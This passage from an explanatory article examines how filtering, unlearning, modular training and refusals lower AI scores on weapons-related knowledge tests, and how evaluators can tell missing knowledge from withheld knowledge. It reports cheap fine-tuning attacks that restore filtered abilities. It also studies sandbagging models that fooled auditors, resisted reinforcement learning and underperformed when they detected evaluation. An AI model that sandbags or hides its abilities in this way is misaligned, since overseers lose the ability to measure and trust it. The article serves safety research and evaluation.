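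Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size, mainly because unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for models trained without any viral proteins. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 for both filtered and unfiltered models.

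In the largest model, filtering reduced the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 on average, but retroviruses were the only family with a clear drop, and some other families hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average could easily think that the filter had worked for every family.

Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, matching the unfiltered model's predictions of viral sequences took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Matching its predictions of mutation effects cost roughly $16 to $23 at the same rates. Restoring the smallest models cost a few cents. The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They trained each model only once and used a single design, so the link between size and cost is less certain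 than the finding that fine-tuning restores performance.

Filtered models could sometimes regain ability without training on the removed sequences. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so the filter still had an effect. But training on closely related, permitted data can evidently recover some of a filtered ability, even though training on unrelated Wikipedia articles recovered none in O'Brien and colleagues' models.

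Earlier evidence is consistent with this. The developers of ESM3-open, a successor to ESM-2, left out a large set of viral proteins and found that the model became much worse at predicting viral mutations, with little loss elsewhere. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of those genomes and improved several dual-use capabilities. As the protein study notes, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so that experiment can't show what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

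*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, discusses a further study of such models. Scale AI, which took part in the study, concludes that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it. The filter may have missed some harmful sequences, or the model may have learned patterns from permitted genomes that also apply to the excluded ones. In either case, a probe of the model's internal activity could find more knowledge than its poor answers suggest.

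### The price of 10,000 training steps

O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training. The protein study cites the same experiment as evidence that someone could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The two claims mostly describe the same attack, so they conflict less than they seem to.

The dollar figure is based on O'Brien and colleagues' statement that the attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The protein researchers take this as the total for all four runs, so a full run would take close to 10 chip-hours and cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour. They are probably right, because a similar figure follows from the size of the run. At six operations per parameter per token, a run with 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. With the efficiency that the protein researchers assume for their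 own models, that would take just over 10 chip-hours. Even if each run had taken 17 hours on both chips, it would have cost only $170.

It is less certain how much of the lost performance $50 would recover. The protein study describes the 10,000 steps as the amount of training needed to recover it. But the original experiment's attack ended at 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues report that the model resisted up to that point and did not fully recover. The $50 is therefore the cost of the attack they ran, and full recovery might cost more. It would probably not cost a great deal more, since ten times as much training would still cost only about $500. Full recovery might also need more varied documents, because a model usually learns less from a third or fourth pass through the same papers than from the first.

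O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering held out more than ten times longer than the safeguards they compared it with. The price of the computing doesn't contradict that, and they don't claim that the computing is a serious barrier. They write that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. Stephen Casper, a co-author, went further in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), saying that the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, because the same paper reports that the filtered models could use dangerous facts from the prompt, and that further training combined with supplied text got past every defence.

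| Source | Model and removed data | Hostile training | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9-billion-parameter language model; dual-use biology | 305 million tokens | Resistant throughout, no full recovery reported | About $50 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1-billion-parameter language model; medicine | 0.1 million tokens | Predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model | Seconds on one chip |
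| The protein study | 3-billion-parameter protein model; viral proteins | Up to 1.3 billion tokens | Predicts viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | $47 to $79 |

Besides computing power, an attacker needs the data and enough skill to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think data could become the main obstacle, and mention that making WMDP's collections and questions cost over $200,000. An attacker wouldn't need the questions, and the papers in the collections come from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so a similar collection would cost less. O'Brien and colleagues guess tens of thousands of dollars. Documents about actual weapons would be harder to find than papers on neighbouring topics, and an attacker might not be able to tell which ones are good.

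For viral proteins, this obstacle barely exists, because most of the sequences are in public databases. The protein researchers suggest controlling access to the most dangerous sequences as well as to the models. One of their results supports this. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families, so the models seem to need data on a family to do well on it. Filtering out sequences that anyone can download makes misuse only slightly less convenient, but the same filter would protect much more if the sequences were hard to obtain.

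### What "absent" means

Good filtering probably keeps much of the weapons-related knowledge out of a model's weights. The Wikipedia test is the best evidence for this. Training on unrelated material can bring back suppressed knowledge, but a filtered model would need a source for the information it never learned.

Knowledge that is absent in this sense can still be easy to add later. A filtered model has already learned the language, the neighbouring science and how to answer questions, so it can learn a missing topic much faster than a new model could. Fast recovery therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the knowledge, at least when the retraining data contain the missing material. The 3-billion-parameter protein model, for example, recovered because researchers retrained it on the viral sequences that had been left out.

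Filtering also doesn't set a sharp limit on what a model can do, because the model may be able to work out excluded information from what it was allowed to learn. The protein model that improved on viruses after training on other proteins is a small example. Stronger models will presumably be better at filling such gaps, although experiments so far also show that filtering reduces larger models' capabilities more. Nobody has published a test of which effect is larger in a model close to the current frontier.

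Filtering is useful in practice because an attacker must supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the safeguards. Without its refusal training, a well-filtered model will comply with requests but lack knowledge of the topic. The attacker must then find the relevant documents and either train the model on them or put them in the prompt. This may be enough to stop a person with no specialist knowledge, but it would hardly hinder a trained biologist with a good collection of papers.

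## Models trained so that the knowledge can be switched on or off

Data filtering produces a model that lacks the chosen knowledge for every user. Some researchers instead train a model on the hazardous material in a way that lets the developer switch that knowledge on or off. These designs are hard to classify because training creates the switch, but the developer can flip it, as with an external filter. Whether the knowledge is absent depends on which copy of the model someone has.

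### Reserving part of a model for one subject

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes an early design called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for one subject. When the model trains on text labelled as being about that subject, only the reserved parameters change. When it trains on text labelled as something else, the software sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove what the model learned about the subject.

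Shilov and colleagues tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either kind of filtering did. Masking needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general performance.

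They then retrained the models until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything. A model that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text, while the masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million. That is roughly two-thirds of the 137 million or so tokens of Wikipedia biology articles in the original training data, which is good evidence that most of the knowledge had gone from the masked model. But the models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the results cover only text prediction, not question answering.

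### A separate module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The team, mostly from the software company AE Studio, collaborated with Anthropic.

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a much smaller module beside it for each dual-use subject:

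output = core(x) + m₁ × virology(x) + m₂ × cybersecurity(x) + …

Here x is the input to the block, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both help predict the text, and training always updates the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the core works well with or without it. Deleting the virology module from every layer after training should leave a model like one trained without the virology papers.

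Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it describes the core as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let that text update the core about half the time. The core therefore learns something directly from the hazardous material, and deleting a module can't remove what it learned this way. They didn't freeze the core every time because, in tests on a small model, doing so isolated the subjects better but made the model worse at general text and at the subjects it was meant to keep.

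### GRAM against filtering and unlearning

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared five versions of the model, one with every module off and four with a single module on.

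They measured performance with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well / that ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model of the same size trained on everything. A ratio of 0.5 means it does as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. Filtering needed five times as much training because each of the five versions had to be a separate model. GRAM's modules also worked well together, so one training run with four modules gives 16 combinations.

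Roland and colleagues also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over many possible next tokens when it reads the unwanted material. They then retrained every model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The MaxEnt model recovered to nearly the level of the ordinary model, while GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did.

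They give exact figures for a smaller version of the test, in which a 26-million-parameter model learned from children's stories and the removable subjects were story topics:

| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

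The filtered models were trained without any stories on the removed topics, yet they still scored 0.78, because most of what helps predict one children's story also helps predict another. Retraining closed about 40% of the remaining gap to the ordinary model for both GRAM and filtering, and about 90% for MaxEnt. All three used the same retraining data, so the extra recovery with MaxEnt must come largely from knowledge still in the weights.

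This is a fair test of whether deleting a module resembles filtering, but it is weak evidence of how much retraining either can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 305 million tokens, about 600 times as many as this test used. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their test represents a limited attacker and that more data would partly restore even a filtered model. They also compared GRAM with only one unlearning method, MaxEnt, so the result doesn't show how GRAM would compare with newer methods designed to survive retraining.

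A simpler design did about as well as GRAM in the 800-million-parameter test. It trains the core on filtered data, then freezes the core and teaches each dual-use subject to a small add-on. Removing the add-on restores exactly the filtered model, so the claim that the knowledge is absent is easier to defend than with GRAM. However, performance fell when several add-ons were on at once, and the design depends on accurate labels.

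### Why missing labels matter

Modular training may be able to contain some of the knowledge that a model picks up from documents a filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parameters have learned Spanish from the labelled text, the model uses them for unlabelled Spanish too, so training mostly changes those parameters. The leakage into the other parameters shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

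Roland and colleagues found a similar benefit when they removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. With all the modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, though its general performance was slightly lower (0.96 against 0.99). In this setting, a model trained on the hazardous text and then stripped of its modules was worse at the dual-use subjects than a model whose developer had tried to filter the text out.

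Roland and colleagues chose at random which labels to remove, but a real classifier is more likely to miss documents that look unlike the obvious examples, such as a paper on another topic that contains a dangerous detail. A module may also be least likely to absorb these documents. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a question for future work.

### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between the models with and without the removed subjects widened as the models grew. The larger models also recovered less of the removed knowledge when retrained. These trends are encouraging, but the two largest sizes had only one run each.

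The improvement in recovery partly results from the test's design. The retraining data stayed at about half a million tokens per subject while the original training data grew a hundredfold. Half a million tokens was about a fifth of the full training set's text on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed collection of documents would face the same difficulty, but one who could gather more documents for a larger model would not.

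The widening gap is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Suppose the 5-billion-parameter model had a compute ratio of 0.4 on cybersecurity (an invented figure). It would predict cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model of that size did 40% of the way through training, after about 40 billion tokens. The 50-million-parameter model was trained on only about 1 billion tokens in total. Because the relative gap can widen while a model's actual score rises, a developer who wants to keep a model below some level of dangerous capability needs the actual score.

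Nobody has yet shown that GRAM lowers a score on a weapons-related test, or that the separation remains after the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Some dangerous skills may also overlap too much with ordinary knowledge to be confined to a module. When Anthropic announced the research, it had not used GRAM in any production model and wrote that "we're not sure it ever will be". The announcement still included that statement on October 6, 2026, which suggests that nothing had changed, although Anthropic could have used GRAM since then without disclosing it.

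### Keeping the knowledge behind a special token

Token Inoculation, also from July 2026, uses a special token to switch the knowledge on or off without separating it from the rest of the model. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continue pretraining a finished chatbot on biology papers, placing the token before each sentence that their software rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The provider leaves the token out when serving ordinary users.

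In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, this cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%. Average accuracy on general biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9% but also reduced the average on the other subjects to 47.9%, mostly because the model refused harmless questions too.

The 17.9% is well below the 25% expected from guessing because the scoring counts refusals as wrong. Lee and colleagues also tested a separate version trained for use as a chatbot. It scored 10.1% without the token and 80.4% when the provider supplied it, slightly above the original model's 79.2%. The weights were the same with and without the token, so the low score is not evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. Typing the token into a question did not help users, and the model refused slightly more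 often.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it must withhold. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%, and measured how selective the refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only the hazardous kind scores 1. Across 24 training runs, models that answered more hazardous questions correctly with the token present also tended to refuse more selectively without it. The correlation was 0.54, and it was 0.68 across 15 runs in a version with longer written answers.

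This is moderate evidence for their claim. Besides leaving the model with less knowledge, wrong answers in the training data could also have confused it in other ways that made its refusals less selective. Rathi and Radford found nearly the opposite, since their model learned to refuse medical questions more readily when it had never learned medicine. The tasks may explain the difference. Rathi and Radford's model only had to tell medical questions from ordinary ones, while Lee and colleagues' model had to separate hazardous biology from harmless virology that uses the same vocabulary. Knowing the subject probably helps more with the finer distinction.

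### Which copy lacks the knowledge

A developer may have several versions of one model: one that answers ordinary users, one with published weights, and the full version in storage. If the model was trained so that its weapons-related knowledge can be switched on or off, a claim that the knowledge is absent can be true of one version and false of another.

| Design | Served to ordinary users | Released as open weights | Developer's stored copy |
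|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | Mostly absent once the reserved parameters are zero | Mostly absent if the developer zeroes them before release | Present if the developer keeps the original version |
| GRAM | Mostly absent from the parts that produce the answer | Mostly absent if the developer deletes the modules before release | Present if the developer keeps the modules |
| Token Inoculation | Present, but the model usually refuses | Present | Present |

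When a GRAM module is off, no prompt can draw on it, so a jailbreak can reach only what the core has learned. But the module may still be on the same server, ready for approved users. A mistake in the access controls could switch it on for the wrong person, and a thief who took the full set of weights would get all the knowledge. GRAM therefore works like filtering when an attacker can only ask questions, but like a removable guardrail when the attacker can reach the developer's systems.

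Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could delete the dual-use modules and publish the rest as an open-weight model. Anyone who downloaded it would have to teach it the missing subjects, as with a filtered model. Switching the modules off but leaving them in the download would not protect anything.

Token Inoculation is a guardrail in every copy of the model, even though training created it. Lee and colleagues designed it for hosted models, and their threat model excludes attackers who have the weights. They say an open-weight release would need further defences.

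As with ordinary filtering, a user can still supply the missing documents in the prompt. In an online discussion of GRAM, a commenter defending the method argued that removing the knowledge would still be useful, because the developer of a hosted model can monitor what users supply and because reading millions of tokens of virology takes a lot of computing.

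## How evaluators tell missing knowledge from withheld knowledge

An evaluator often has to judge a finished model without knowing how its developer trained it. The evaluator can't determine the cause of a low score from the score alone, but further tests can rule some causes out. These tests range in effort from looking more closely at the answers to training a second model from scratch.

### Sorting the answers

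The evaluator can start by separately counting correct answers, wrong answers, refusals by the model and blocks by an external filter, rather than marking everything except a correct answer as wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and refuses the other 600. The same results then give very different figures:

score = 300 / 1,000 = 30%

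accuracy on attempted questions = 300 / 400 = 75%

accuracy with no refusals = anywhere from 300 / 1,000 = 30% to (300 + 600) / 1,000 = 90%

The 30% score counts every refusal as missing knowledge. The 75% score is a fair estimate only if the model knows as much about the questions it refuses as about those it answers, and there is little reason to expect that. The range from 30% to 90% doesn't depend on that assumption, but it is too wide to be very informative. The bottom of the range is also unrealistic on a four-option test, because a model that guessed at random on the 600 refused questions would get about 150 right, raising its score to 45%.

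It also matters whether a filter or the model itself stopped the answer. If a filter had blocked 500 of the 600 questions and the model had refused only 100, the range would be the same. But running the weights without the filter would remove all 500 blocks, and the 100 refusals would remain until someone removed the refusal training.

The range is much narrower when refusals are rare. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, to three other open-weight models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.3% on WMDP's biology questions and refused 0.63% of them. Even if it knew the answer to every question it refused, its score would rise only to about 86.9%. In cybersecurity it scored 61.4%, well below the 70.5% of Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, but it refused just 0.45% of the questions, so refusals can't explain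 the gap. CWM refused none of the biology or chemistry questions, so its lower scores of 78.1% in biology and 64.6% in chemistry must have another cause.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) sorted the replies of 34 models to 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates reached 98.2%, but no model claimed to lack the information more than 0.8% of the time.

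Evaluators who count only explicit refusals can mistake other refusals for a lack of skill. In Meta's hacking challenges, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice without carrying out any of the steps, which may have contributed to its score of zero on the hardest group. Answers in the wrong format can also make a model appear to know less than it does. CWM and Llama 4 Maverick occasionally gave such answers to multiple-choice questions, so Meta had another model extract the intended answer before scoring.

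Sorting responses can largely rule out explicit refusals and visible blocks, but it doesn't show why a model answered wrongly. A model may choose the wrong option because it never learned the fact, because unlearning disrupted its processing of the subject, or because it is underperforming deliberately.

### Reading the probabilities

An evaluator with access to a model's weights can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters instead of reading the written reply. Refusals and external filters don't affect this score. If a model scores 30% on its written replies and 80% on its probabilities, most of the knowledge is present but withheld from the written replies. If both scores are low, refusal is probably not the main cause.

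A low score based on answer probabilities is still weak evidence that the knowledge is missing. RMU lowers such scores while leaving much of the knowledge in the weights, and Turani and colleagues' redirection method lowers them without changing the weights. Scoring by probabilities also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers, so it can understate how well a modern model could answer hard questions.

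Evaluators of hosted models may not be able to use this test, because the service may not provide the probabilities. Even if it does, a filter can block the question before it reaches the model.

### Testing a model without refusal training

Developers can test a helpful-only model without the external filter. If it scores much higher than the released version, the safeguards were lowering the released version's score. Outside evaluators rarely have such a model, but they can approximate one for an open-weight model by removing its refusals, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen.

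Meta did not test a version of CWM with its safeguards trained away, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This makes little difference to the WMDP scores, since CWM refused almost none of the questions. It matters more for the hacking challenges, where Meta acknowledges that safety training may explain some of the vague answers.

If the helpful-only model also scores low, refusal training and filters are unlikely to be the cause. It may instead have learned from the same filtered data as the released model, or the developer may have applied unlearning to both. It may also be underperforming without refusing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training aimed only at explicit refusals could teach a model to underperform in less obvious ways. They also tried training away the refusals of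 two models that a separate team had trained to do badly on tests. Refusals fell to near zero, but the scores didn't rise, and most fell.

Some earlier studies had restored hidden abilities with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test questions, which may explain the difference. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't treat the absence of refusals as proof that a model is performing as well as it can.

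### Comparing models trained with and without the data

The clearest evidence that missing data caused a low score comes from training two models that differ only in whether they learned from the hazardous data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. But a filter that removes biology papers might also remove biology exam questions, in which case the filtered model would score lower partly because it had less practice with the exam format.

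O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model scored lower than an unfiltered one because it was less familiar with the multiple-choice format. They trained both models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from their biology word list. Both models gained about 2 percentage points on the more reliable WMDP biology questions, but the filtered one still did significantly worse, so unfamiliarity with the format explains very little of the gap.

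If the models trained with and without filtering both score low, filtering isn't the main cause. Both may be too small to learn the subject, or the test may measure it badly. This comparison is rarely available for the largest models because it requires a second full training run. It also tests the developer's filtering method on a particular pair of models, so an outside evaluator can't use it to examine a single finished model.

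### Which training restores the score

Further training is more practical, but the meaning of the result depends on the training data. If a model's score recovers after training on unrelated text, or on other facts as in Deeb and Roger's independent-facts test, this shows that the knowledge was already in the weights. Recovery after training on the missing answers doesn't show this, because the model could have learned them from that training.

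The speed of learning helps with that last case only if the evaluator can give the same training to a second model that has the same general ability but never saw the material, and few evaluators have such a model.

If further training fails to recover the knowledge, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the training may have been too short or badly chosen. The evidence is stronger if the same training recovers the knowledge in a model known to be withholding it.

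### Flaws in the WMDP questions

All of these tests depend on questions that measure knowledge, and many of WMDP's biology questions measure it poorly. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on the biology questions by always picking the longest option. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, a paper from 2024, gives 42% for the same strategy. The scores may differ because the two studies measured length or handled ties differently. The 2024 paper also reports that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear.

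The same paper tested Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with each question's options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order. Given only the options, without the question, it still got 39 of those 172 right in every order and 72 right in at least 20 orders.

Larger models also score well when they see only the answer options. The three that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12% this way. The highest scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

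O'Brien and colleagues call the 868 questions that remain without the guessable ones WMDP-Bio Robust. Their other corrected set, Verified Cloze, has 1,076 questions and scores the full text of each possible answer separately:

score of an answer = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and each p is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by n prevents short answers from winning just because they contain fewer tokens. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions from this set because they make sense only with all the options in view.

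The answer options in the Robust set still contain some clues. The published scores imply that the three larger models answered between 27% and 34% of its questions correctly from the options alone. The two filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored 34.7% and 33.9% on the same set when also shown the questions, about the same as the best options-only score. Much of the knowledge that seemed to remain after filtering could therefore be good guessing. But the best options-only score came from a much larger model with more knowledge of biology, so the similar scores don't prove that the filtered models had no relevant knowledge.

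*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, notes that a model shown only the answer options may work out the missing question and answer it properly, rather than exploit a flaw in the test. Leaving out every question that models can answer from the options alone may therefore discard some that do test knowledge. To separate the two cases, the toolkit prompts models to reason through the options, choose an answer and guess the original question.

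Verified Cloze avoids this problem but leaves less room for a score to fall, because O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on it, 11 points above chance. A near-chance score is therefore less informative on Verified Cloze than on a test where an unprotected model does well.

Guessing can also make it look as if a model has recovered lost knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 WMDP cybersecurity questions, using a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone unlearning. An attempt to restore the knowledge raised accuracy on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). A difference that large in that direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is only a hint. Still, an evaluator who sees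 a score recover should check whether the gains are mostly on questions a model could guess, for example by choosing the longest option.

The wording of the instructions also affects the result. Meta tested CWM with six sets of instructions, and the model's score on questions about human pathogens ranged from 28.9% to 34.0%. Testing several versions and reporting the best score reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of poor instructions for missing knowledge.

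### Password-locked models

A sandbagging model's true ability is usually unknown. To study hidden abilities that were known, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can measure how much of that ability other methods bring out without the password.

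The models were small by current standards, and most had about 7 billion parameters. In tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one type of problem could also restore performance on other types.

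Greenblatt and colleagues found that poor demonstrations worked less well than good ones, no matter how many they used. When they had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, they still recovered most of the hidden ability with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This worked as long as the demonstrations weren't too bad.

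These results were encouraging, but a password-locked model has only been trained to behave in two ways and has no goal that hiding its knowledge would serve. A model that underperformed deliberately might resist further training or respond to it differently.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could recognise sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. A second team had to find them, and could compare the five with a small model it knew to be honest.

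The two sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, and Oak only on hacking puzzles. Two of the honest models had odd habits meant to confuse the investigators, such as overusing double negatives. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

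In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours but could not train the models, and they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for release. They expected Yew to do better because it seemed large, so they mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

Reading the models' answers did not reveal that Cedar was withholding knowledge, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Its trainers had also taught it to match a smaller model's answer probabilities, so comparing those probabilities would probably not have exposed it either. Changing the instructions was no more reliable, because some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even when the instructions were irrelevant.

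Probes of the models' internal activity worked better. Those trained to recognise dishonest statements gave consistently high readings for Cedar, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the result. Double negatives also triggered the probes in an honest model, and the probes failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored its full performance and convinced them that it was sandbagging. But they ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, and they finished with two of the five models classified correctly, slightly below the 2.5 that coin flips would average. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The hidden trigger raised it by only 13,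 so the size of a recovery doesn't reliably measure how much a model was hiding.

Training on a different test worked for Cedar but not for Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging on biology questions therefore needs good answers to biology questions to train the model on.

Single demonstrations also helped some honest models. One improved by 10 points on a difficult science test, which kept the investigators wrongly suspicious of it. Such a gain can mislead evaluators looking for dishonest models, but it is useful for measuring capability because it shows that the first score was too low, whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, even when evaluators can't prove it is present.

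The game involved one team of investigators and only two sandbagging models in its main round, both built from the same original, so its results can't give a reliable detection rate. In an easier practice round, the investigators caught one of two sandbagging models and didn't wrongly flag any of the others. The main round tested them against deliberate, skilled concealment, and accidental sandbagging might be easier to spot.

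### Adding noise and reinforcement learning

Evaluators can also look for hidden ability by making small random changes to a model's weights. This noise normally makes a model worse, but it may disrupt sandbagging before it does much damage to the underlying ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) introduced this test. In one experiment, a model underperformed on school mathematics after researchers gave it documents about sandbagging, but returned to full performance when they deleted a phrase about monitoring from its instructions. Evaluators could therefore easily miss this kind of sandbagging, or accidentally cause it, by changing a single phrase.

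When Taylor and colleagues added noise to Cedar and Oak after the game, the best score was on average 9.4% higher than the original on tasks where the models were sandbagging, compared with 3.8% higher on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent from task to task, so it would be hard to use as a test of a single model.

Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (April 2026) that reinforcement learning can fail to restore a hidden ability. They trained several versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform and then rewarded them for correct answers. One version's accuracy on WMDP biology questions rose from about 25% to over 50%, but another's didn't rise. That version had learned to always pick the shortest option, so its answers to a given question probably varied too little for reinforcement learning to find better ones.

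A third version had a simulated search tool and underperformed only when its instructions marked the question as part of an evaluation. On those questions, reinforcement learning made it less accurate, while supervised training on correct examples raised its accuracy from 80% to 98% within 10 steps. Both figures include help from the search tool, so they don't measure only what the model remembers.

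Jang and colleagues could also detect that their models were underperforming by having another AI model read the answers. They consider this unsurprising because the models reasoned openly about underperforming. They also found that some leading models can reason about holding back during training if they have enough information about their situation, but are less inclined to act on that reasoning. Sandbagging is therefore possible, but there is little evidence so far that it explains ordinary models' low scores on weapons-related knowledge.

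### Matching tests to causes

The table shows the result to expect from each test if a low score has only one cause. The paired model is a second model whose training included the hazardous data and which has the same safeguards as the first.

| Cause of the low score | Sorted answers | Probabilities | Helpful-only model without a filter | Paired model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
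| Data left out of training | Mostly wrong | Low | Low | Scores higher | Recovers if the training supplies the material |
| Model too small to learn the subject | Mostly wrong | Low | Low | Also low | Little recovery |
| Unlearning | Mostly wrong | Usually low | Low if the developer also applied unlearning to it | Also low | Often recovers after training on other facts or unrelated text |
| Refusal training | Refusals or vague answers | High | High | Also low | Recovers after brief training to comply |
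| External filter | Blocks | High if the evaluator runs the weights directly | High | Also low | Not needed, since the developer can switch the filter off |
| Faulty scoring or weak elicitation | Wrong or badly formatted | Higher if the format was the problem | Often low | Also low | May improve after practice with the test |
| Sandbagging | Wrong but plausible | Can be low | Can be low | Can also be low | Usually recovers after correct demonstrations; reinforcement learning may fail |

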